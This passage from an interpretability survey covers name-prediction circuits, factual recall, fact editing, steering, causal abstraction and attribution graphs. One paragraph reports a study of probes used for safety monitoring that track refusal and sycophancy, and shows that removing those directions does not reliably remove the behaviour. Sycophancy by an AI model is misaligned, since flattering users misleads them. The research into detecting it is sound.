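The study explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it expects a name at all. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, point out that anything that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference between them. The role of the MLPs is also unclear. The model can still do the task when almost any single MLP is removed, but not when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed together.

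### A head that removes a prediction

Two heads in the circuit lower the logit of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and found that it behaves similarly there. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war".

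The head can find "love" because its query reads the model's current prediction from the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues checked this in the weights by using each token's unembedding vector as the query. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key came from the same token. When the head attends to a token, its output weights place that token among the ten whose logits fall most for 84.7% of the vocabulary.

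To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' own logits. The stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect, measured by how closely the model's output probabilities matched those of the intact model. Few explanations of a single component have been tested on such a wide range of text.

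Copy suppression removes support for a word that earlier components have already promoted. In the "love" example this can decide the answer, but in the name task it only narrows the correct name's lead. Two suppressing heads also account for 39% of the self-repair in the name task, because the prediction of "Mary" is weaker without the name movers, which leaves these heads less to suppress. Backup heads also contribute to the repair. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers are copying, and attend to it more once the name movers are gone.

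### The name circuit in larger models

In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) recovered the circuit's main connections without patching. Their method, UNPACK, starts with each component's contribution to a logit and divides the credit among the earlier components that shaped its queries, keys and values (or, for an MLP, its neurons' activations). It repeats this until all the credit reaches the input words.

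In GPT-2 Small, S-inhibition heads were typically the strongest influence on the name movers' queries. Duplicate token and induction heads ranked near the top for the S-inhibition heads' values, as did previous token heads for the induction heads' keys. All three results match the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by intervention. However, the method attributes a lot of influence to early components simply because many paths pass through them. The expected heads stood out only when the researchers looked at queries, keys or values separately. The method is therefore better suited to checking a proposed circuit than to finding an unknown one.

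UNPACK can also test for the circuit's effect in models where nobody has mapped it. If a model detects the repeated name, the second "John" should contribute less to the logit of "John" than the first does. The table gives each position's credit for the relevant name, as a percentage of all positive credit. The last column is a control in which a name that occurs only once replaces the second "John".

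| Model | First "John" | Second "John" | Unrepeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 22.2 | 7.3 | 23.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 26.2 | 1.5 | 30.9 |
| Pythia 410M | 48.8 | −18.1 | 19.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41.3 | −39.6 | 15.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 35.1 | 3.4 | 32.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 33.9 | −29.3 | 14.7 |

The pattern holds in every model, although it is weaker in Pythia 2.8B than in the models on either side of it. This is good evidence that the models all treat a repeated name differently. It doesn't establish that they use the same kinds of heads, because the researchers assigned credit by decomposing ordinary runs and didn't remove the proposed circuit from the Pythia models.

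### Where a model looks up a fact

In the name task, the answer is already in the prompt, but to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the model must supply "Seattle" from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where this happens. They added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored internal states to see which ones brought the prediction back.

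Restoring states had a large effect at two sites: the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, where most of the effect came from MLPs, and the final position in the upper layers, where most of it came from attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in all four models tested. The late site is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there, so the early site became the candidate for where facts are stored. Its apparent strength depends partly on the method, since Zhang and Nanda found a much higher peak at such sites when they added noise than when they swapped one subject for another.

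Meng and colleagues then changed facts by editing one MLP at the early site. Let $k$ be the activations of the MLP's neurons at the last subject token, $W$ the matrix that turns them into the MLP's output, and $v^*$ an output that would make the model give a new answer. The edit is

$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^\top, \qquad \hat{k}^\top k = 1$$

so that $W'k = v^*$. The vector $\hat{k}$ is chosen to have little overlap with the neuron activations common in other text, which limits side effects. The edits carried over to other phrasings while remaining specific to the subject. Many researchers took this success as evidence that the edited MLP was where the model stored the fact.

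### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe three stages by which a fact gets from the subject to the final position. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple".

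Early MLPs first add information about the subject at its last token. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words that the logit lens reads from that token also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

The final position then receives information about the relation, here "is owned by", and later about the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this by blocking the final position's attention in a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

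Finally, attention heads extract the requested attribute. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the answer was the top word in the attention output of at least one layer. In those cases it had ranked about 1,000th, on average, at the subject position, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word. The evidence for the first and third stages comes partly from the logit lens, which can miss information in early layers. Blocking attention in a few layers cannot stop information that has already moved through others.

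Google DeepMind's study of athletes traced how Pythia 2.8B recalls an athlete's sport. Attention in the first two layers gathers the parts of the name at its last token, where the early MLPs then look up the sport. A single head in layer 16 does much of the extraction of the sport from that token. The researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear reader built from that head's weights and the unembedding, and it gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. The study covers only three sports, and only athletes whose sport the model could already give correctly.

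The relative importance of MLPs and attention in recalling facts also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-style models but found that attention matters more in Qwen-based ones.

### Adding up partial answers

Geva and colleagues' third stage suggests that the final position retrieves one particular attribute from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found a less selective process in Pythia 2.8B. They split each head's direct logit attribution by the words it attended to, separating the subject's contribution from the relation's.

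For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read mainly from "country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs at the final position also promote countries in general. "Italy" wins because it gets support from both directions. With invented numbers:

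| Contribution | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Either contribution alone leaves "Italy" tied with another word. Together they put "Italy" 2 logits ahead of the next candidate, which would give it a probability of 79% if these words were the only candidates.

The heads that read the subject are also active when their information is irrelevant. For example, given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still promotes "basketball". The correct answer can therefore score lower than a different attribute of the same subject, or than a more common answer to the same question.

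Chughtai and colleagues supported part of this account with an intervention. They replaced the output of the main relation-reading heads with the same heads' output for other subjects, and performance didn't fall on average, so those heads don't appear to depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggest this is less true in larger models. The dataset was small and handwritten. They also counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the top ten tokens, so the study is better evidence of how support for an answer accumulates than of which token the model ranks first.

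### Several layers, and more than one way through them

These accounts assign stages of recall to ranges of layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which individual layers must process a subject before the model can answer. They used two operations to test Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

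Lock finds the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. It copies the state of "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into every later layer at the same position, so the subject's representation stops changing while the rest of the model runs normally. The lookup ends at the earliest layer whose state can be copied this way with the model still outputting "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

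Isolate tests whether a chosen list of layers, such as layers 4 and 8, is enough to process a name. Layer 4 receives the original embedding of "Angela Merkel", as if there were no layers before it, and layer 8 receives layer 4's output. The skipped layers receive activations from a run about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Any information that reaches later words from the skipped layers therefore favours "English", so if the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel.

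A search then builds a path by skipping as many layers as possible without losing the answer, and repeating this from the layer it reaches. The average path had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one, so no single layer looks up a typical fact. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer, so "non-contiguous" describes them well. Only 33.1% of Llama's paths did, and most ran through consecutive early layers.

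When Hochman and colleagues allowed paths to end later, they found a different path that also worked in about 80% of cases in both models. These alternatives were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, the early part of one path also worked when joined to the later part of the other.

The final state of the subject is also often not enough by itself. When the researchers gave the later layers only that state and replaced all earlier states of the subject with those of another person, Llama lost the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Other positions evidently read information from the subject while the lookup is still running, so enrichment and extraction overlap.

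The evidence still supports the broad sequence that Geva and colleagues described, in which early layers process the subject and the final position uses the result, but not the idea that a fact sits in one layer. It is unclear how much of the redundancy matters in normal use, because the interventions force the model onto alternative paths that, as Hochman and colleagues acknowledge, it may never use otherwise. The depth of those paths also depends on the method. Llama's alternative paths ended around layer 18 when the skipped layers held the subject's own state instead of another person's. In most of the prompts, the relation also came before the subject, so information about which attribute to look up was already available when the model processed the subject.

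### Why editing a fact doesn't locate it

Hase and colleagues (2023) showed that the layer identified by causal tracing is often not the best place to edit a fact, and that edits to other layers can change the fact just as well. This suggests that causal tracing doesn't always find where a fact is stored, since that should be the best place to edit it.

One explanation, suggested by Hochman and colleagues, is that if a lookup needs several layers in sequence, changing the output of any one of them can change the result, even if that layer stores little of the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the fact is stored. The explanation fits their results, although they didn't edit any facts to test it. They also found alternative paths that could preserve the old answer, so a successful edit presumably has to override those too.

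Edits also fail in a way that suggests they change only one route to a fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) compares editing methods and includes published results for Meng and colleagues' method on GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer to 98% of the original prompts and 95% of paraphrases, but it succeeded on only 2.8% of reverse questions, which give the new answer and ask for the subject. An edit at the subject's position affects what the model retrieves when it reads the subject, and a reverse question starts from the new answer instead.

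### When the second lookup starts too late

Some questions require two lookups. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If the prompt had named Lennon, early layers could have looked up facts about him. Here, the model identifies him only after the first lookup. By then it may already have passed the layers that would do the second, and information cannot return to an earlier layer within one forward pass.

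Biran and colleagues (2024) proposed this timing problem as a cause of wrong answers to two-step questions. They tested it by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model another pass through the layers in between. For many questions that models had answered wrongly, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Trying many pairs of layers gives many chances of success, so the result is better evidence that timing can cause failures than of how often it does.

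The deeper paths in Llama and Qwen suggest that a lookup can succeed despite a late start, since middle layers can still complete many lookups. But Hochman and colleagues tested only one-step facts about subjects named in the prompt. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" before "red", which suggests that this more recent model completed both steps in time on that prompt. Models can also avoid the late start by writing out their reasoning. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name enters at the first layer, and the second lookup can use the whole network.

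### Late handoffs in diffusion models

The models discussed so far process text from left to right. Masked diffusion language models instead fill in blanks anywhere in a text, and every position can attend to every other. The subject's position can therefore receive information about the relation even when the relation comes later in the sentence.

Guo and colleagues traced factual recall in one such model, LLaDA-8B, by masking the subject and then restoring its internal states. Restoring the first layer's attention output at the subject recovered 24% of the lost probability of the answer, and restoring the next eight MLPs recovered 78%. Restoring both recovered 94%. Most of the first layer's contribution came from attention to the relation, so the model combines subject and relation almost immediately.

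The result nevertheless reaches the answer position very late. Up to about layer 24, restoring the state at the subject recovered most of the answer's probability, while restoring the state at the blank recovered almost none. This reversed between about layers 25 and 28. When the researchers restored the early layers but left layers 18 to 25 corrupted at the subject, recovery fell from 95% to 2%, so those later layers are necessary even though the lookup happens earlier. Dream-7B, another diffusion model, showed a similar late switch. In such a model, a probe at the subject could presumably find the answer many layers before anything at the blank depended on it.

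### Routing and writing heads in vision-language models

When a model accepts images, a picture can contradict what the model learned in training. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked for the object's usual colour, the models answered correctly 18% to 56% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% when the picture had normal colours.

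To find out how a model overrides the picture, Lietzow and colleagues used cases where it answered both questions correctly, giving "blue" for the strawberry in the picture and "red" for strawberries in general. They patched activations between the two questions and identified a small set of heads, mostly in the second half of the network, that shifted the answer. Setting these heads' outputs to zero at the final position switched 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture. It changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture, so it did not just damage the model in general.

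Under the logit lens, a few late heads directly promoted colour words, while most of the others promoted neither colour even though they affected the answer. Lietzow and colleagues call the first group writing heads and the second routing heads. The division resembles the one in GPT-2 Small, where name movers write the answer and S-inhibition heads determine what the name movers copy. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads shifted attention between the image and the text depending on the question. In PaliGemma, their attention hardly changed, so the difference had to come from the information at the positions they attended to.

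The contrast between answers based on the picture and answers based on stored knowledge depends partly on how the researchers selected the heads. When they selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question the same, removing those heads switched up to 41% of answers about the picture. Picture-based answers therefore also depend on particular heads, though less than knowledge-based answers do. The asymmetry appeared again in a second set of images that went beyond colour, such as a snowplough clearing sand, but each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

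## Changing one direction to test whether a feature is used

Removing an attention head removes everything it writes, which may include several unrelated features. To test a single feature, researchers change an activation along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. The hard part is showing that the model itself uses the direction they chose.

### Three operations on a direction

Let $h$ be an activation and $v$ a direction of length 1, so that $v \cdot h$ is the activation's coordinate along $v$. Steering adds a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of the direction:

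$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Directional ablation, or projecting the direction out, sets the coordinate to zero:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

An exchange sets the coordinate in run B to its value in run A, so it is activation patching confined to one direction:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

To exchange a larger subspace, researchers do the same for each of several perpendicular directions. Suppose $v$ is the first axis, the activation is (3, 1) and the other run has (−2, 5):

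| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Steering with $\alpha = 4$ | (7, 1) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 1) |
| Exchange | (−2, 1) |

Steering tests sufficiency and directional ablation tests necessity. An exchange can test either, depending on whether it restores an answer or breaks one.

Steering can push the coordinate far outside the range that ordinary text produces, because nothing limits $\alpha$. Zero can also be an unusual value, so replacing the coordinate with its average is sometimes less disruptive, as it is for whole components. Exchanging the coordinate for its value from another run avoids this problem because the model did produce that value.

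### Removing everything a probe can read

Projecting out the direction that a probe reads may not remove the property, because a second probe may recover it from other directions. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues (2021) therefore train a linear probe, project out what it reads, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing. Then they run the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions, since losing many directions can damage a model whatever they contain. In BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, how accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing that property changed the model's predictions.

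The method does not remove information that only a nonlinear reader could extract. It can also remove too much, because properties that occur together in the training examples share directions.

A small independent study of probes for safety monitoring shows the second problem. It looked for directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four families of open models. It used two methods, subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and fitting a linear probe. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour, and steering along them changed it, but projecting them out often did not. In Gemma 2, removing the mean-difference direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it, while removing the probe's direction did lower it. In Llama 3, only removing the mean-difference direction reduced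 sycophancy.

The study's explanation is that a difference of averages picks up anything that separates the two sets of prompts, such as formality, so projecting it out may delete mostly formality. After the study corrected for the largest source of variation within each set, removing the Gemma direction lowered refusals by 17 points. This supports the explanation for Gemma, although the study used the same data to choose its rule for when to apply the correction. The study also treats projection as the only proof that a model uses a direction, which goes too far because self-repair can hide the effect of removing one.

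### Matching a model to an algorithm

Exchanges can also test a claim about how a model computes its answer. Suppose a model sees two pairs of shapes and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and answers "yes" if the two results agree.

| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
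|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| B with A's first result | No | No | Yes |

The last row is an interchange intervention on the algorithm. If the model stores the first result along some direction, exchanging the values along that direction between the runs should also make the model answer "yes". Neither run gives that answer on its own, so the exchange cannot produce it by copying the other run's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges after which the model gives the algorithm's answer. If the model and the algorithm give the same answer after every exchange, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model, a simpler causal account of the same computation.

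Geiger and colleagues first applied this idea to groups of neurons in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Because a feature can lie along a direction that involves many neurons, they later developed distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This method keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to train a rotation of the activation space until exchanging a chosen set of the new coordinates gives the algorithm's answers. In a small network trained on a task like the one with the shapes, the search found coordinates that matched the algorithm exactly, though individual neurons did not.

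The search selects for directions that produce the desired output when researchers change them, much as training a probe selects for whatever predicts a label. It can therefore find a direction that the model does not use in normal runs.

### Opening a path the model does not normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can happen. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output is $x$. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first also equals $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

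An input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1). Replacing the third value with the one from an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. The exchange can also be made along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two values, neither of which normally affects the output. The two inputs differ in their first hidden value, and this exchange moves part of that difference into the second. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5.

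Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small's circuit for predicting a name. They searched for a direction that records which of the two names comes first, both in the hidden activations of an MLP and, separately, in the residual stream. The table shows the percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names that each exchange removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

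| What they exchanged | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part its readers ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the ignored part is what its output matrix cannot transmit. That matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so it ignores at least three quarters of the dimensions. For the residual stream, the ignored part is what the name mover heads do not read. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the ignored part, and exchanging the whole MLP activation slightly favored the right name. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

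The same mechanism could explain why successfully editing a fact in an MLP doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers of GPT-2 XL, editing a fact with Meng and colleagues' method is close to intervening on one direction of the MLP. When they removed the part of this direction that the output matrix maps to zero, the intervention had almost no effect. An edit can therefore work by creating a new path through an MLP that never stored the fact.

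Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction can also have an ignored part. In the tiny network, they calculate that removing this part from the third value's direction reduces the output after the exchange from 5 to 1.8. But they don't rescale the shortened vector to length 1, as the exchange formula requires. With the vector rescaled, the output is 5 again. The combined direction also gives 5 under the corrected test, so we can't use the tiny network to decide whether the test is fair.

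Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. Exchanging the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. They also object that Makelov and colleagues, in a separate experiment on facts, trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training could simply produce a direction that returns the other answer. Makelov and colleagues defend measuring the logit gap by arguing that several components often contribute to the same prediction, and that three with this much effect would change it.

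Both groups nevertheless conclude that this MLP does little to convey the names' order in normal runs. Wu and colleagues' own search reached 4% accuracy in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The residual-stream direction is also supported by its cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction that Makelov and colleagues computed without optimising for the model's output, the one that most affects which name the name movers attend to.

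### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Searching only over rotations is restrictive, because some features may not lie along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search can use any reversible map, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every input produces a distinct state at each layer and that every possible output can be produced by some state at each layer. A flexible enough map can identify the inputs from the states and choose a new state that gives the required answer, so the map itself can carry out the algorithm.

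They then trained nonlinear maps on the name task, using Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even in untrained models with random weights.

In the same study, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training, so testing on new names exposes this kind of fit. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model using a variable in nonlinear form, although small recurrent networks do. Restricting the search to linear maps was therefore a reasonable default.

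But linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search can join a direction that tracks one property to a direction that controls another. Suppose one coordinate records the subject's gender (−2 for a man, 2 for a woman) and another controls the verb's number (−1 for "is", 1 for "are"). "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "The woman" gives (2, −1). Replacing the first state's component along the diagonal between the axes with the second state's component gives (0, 1), and the model writes "are". This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb's number.

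Unlike the second value in the tiny network, the number coordinate is active in ordinary runs, so working in the residual stream does not protect against false features. In this invented case, a normal run exposes the mistake because the model still writes "is" after "The woman". A false feature that agreed with the model's usual answers would be harder to detect. *Parasite Features* reports finding such features with linear maps in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a model represents each variable.

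### Different steering vectors with similar effects

Steering has its own version of this problem. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives from an activation to the logits, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha J v$. Any vector $u$ with $Ju = 0$ can join $v$ without changing this result:

$$J(v + u) = Jv$$

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes that outputs alone cannot determine a unique steering vector. The proof holds only for this linear approximation. $J$ also differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the output for one prompt may change it for another.

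They tested the idea on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector barely changed how strongly the output showed the trait. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the 0.2 they treated as the threshold for a meaningful difference. This is weak evidence for rival explanations, because the altered vector still contains all of the original.

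They also compared vectors from two unrelated methods, a difference of averages and the direction of greatest variation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the steered outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This small difference is striking only if both vectors changed the text substantially, because the measure compares the two outputs with each other and would also be small if neither vector did much. The sign of a direction of greatest variation is also arbitrary, so describing the two vectors as "nearly opposite" means little.

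The algebra still limits what successful steering can show. To narrow the candidates, researchers need evidence beyond the output, such as which components write to the direction and which read it.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, question whether steering reveals anything about normal behaviour. They prove, under standard assumptions about the model and its training, that a steered activation is almost surely one that no prompt could produce. Possible prompts are countable, so their activations are like isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation will almost certainly fall between them.

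An exact match is a very strict standard, since even a tiny push would fail it. How close steered states come to natural ones matters more, and the theorem does not cover that. Experiments on three models with up to about a billion parameters give some evidence. A search that tried every vocabulary token recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. The steered states were well away from any state a token would produce at that position. The nearest tokens still usually spelled out the original prompt, so the push had not moved the state close to that of some other prompt.

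Steering can show how later layers respond to a state that the model may never enter. An exchange can also create such a state, because it combines one coordinate from run A with all the others from run B. Researchers can still control whether the coordinate they change stays within its usual range.

### Models that recover while steering continues

Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the direction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Once, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. While still being steered, it then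 wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in under 1%. None of 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. The count included only explicit restarts, so it would have missed silent recoveries. The models also differed in design and training, so these results do not isolate the effect of size.

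Reading its own off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model restart, even if it does not detect the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave that text to the same model without steering, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% with steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about 50% of those with steering.

It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after a correction. Its text scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 in the model's own text after a correction. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the particular wording of the correction or from some internal process.

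The team also found 26 autoencoder features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero reduced the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features that were active equally often and equally strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, which is within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still happen without them.

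A test of a feature should measure how changing the direction affects the next token as well as the full answer. A long answer mixes the immediate effect of the change with the effect of text the model has already written.

### A graded set of tests

The tests below start with the weakest claim. The example is a direction at "Jordan" that might carry the fact that he plays basketball.

| Test | What a researcher does | What a pass rules out |
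|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Reads the sport of athletes absent from the probe's training | The probe has only memorised its examples |
| Sufficiency | Exchanges the direction with a golfer's and checks whether the model now favours "golf" | Later layers cannot respond to the direction |
| Necessity | Removes the direction and checks whether the margin for "basketball" falls | The model answers just as well without it |
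| Matched random controls | Repeats both interventions with random directions and changes of the same size | Any disturbance of that size would do the same |
| Specificity | Checks that answers about Jordan's age and birthplace stay the same | The direction carries his whole identity, or changing it damages the model generally |
| Natural levels | Moves the coordinate only between values seen in ordinary text | The effect appears only under an extreme push |

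Failing a test is less informative than passing it. A direction the model uses can still fail a necessity test if the model has a backup copy of the information, and it may fail a sufficiency test if it holds only part of that information.

A random direction is a weak control. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, removing a random direction had much less effect than removing a sham direction, so a fair control should be fitted by the same procedure as the real direction.

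A false direction can pass the tests for both sufficiency and necessity. In the tiny network, removing the combined direction from (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the direction passes the necessity test as well. Examining its two parts separately shows that one varies with the input but cannot affect the output, while the other can affect the output but never varies in normal runs. If a direction is genuine, the part that later components read should itself carry the information in normal runs.

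## Graphs of features from prompt to output

Researchers need to know which direction to test before they can test it. An attribution graph instead starts from a prompt and maps the features that were active while the model chose its next word, with arrows showing how strongly each feature influenced the others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced these graphs using a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.

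### A sparse stand-in for the MLPs

Features are hard to trace through an MLP because one feature usually involves many nonlinear neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this by training a transcoder, a wider layer that predicts the MLP's output from its input with only a few units active at a time. The transcoder's units serve as the features.

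Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{enc}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{dec}\, a^{\ell'}$$

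JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases. Barez and colleagues still reported about 50% in their 2026 survey.

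To study one prompt, researchers therefore also copy the attention weights and normalisation divisors from the original run, and add an error term for each MLP to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. These additions guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the computation.

With attention and normalisation fixed, features affect one another linearly. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

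$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, including paths through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If a "Texas" feature receives 3 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −0.5 from an error term, its input is 3.5. Unlike direct logit attribution, the graph therefore includes effects that pass through later features.

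The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the model both works out the state first and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features for saying a capital, and the two paths combine to support "Austin". A shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside these paths.

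Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" left "Texas" largely unchanged.

The researchers then took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and inhibited "Texas". Claude answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the inhibition tests, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the inserted state's capital. The features for some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly.

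Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is guaranteed. The intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answer, which are not guaranteed to match it.

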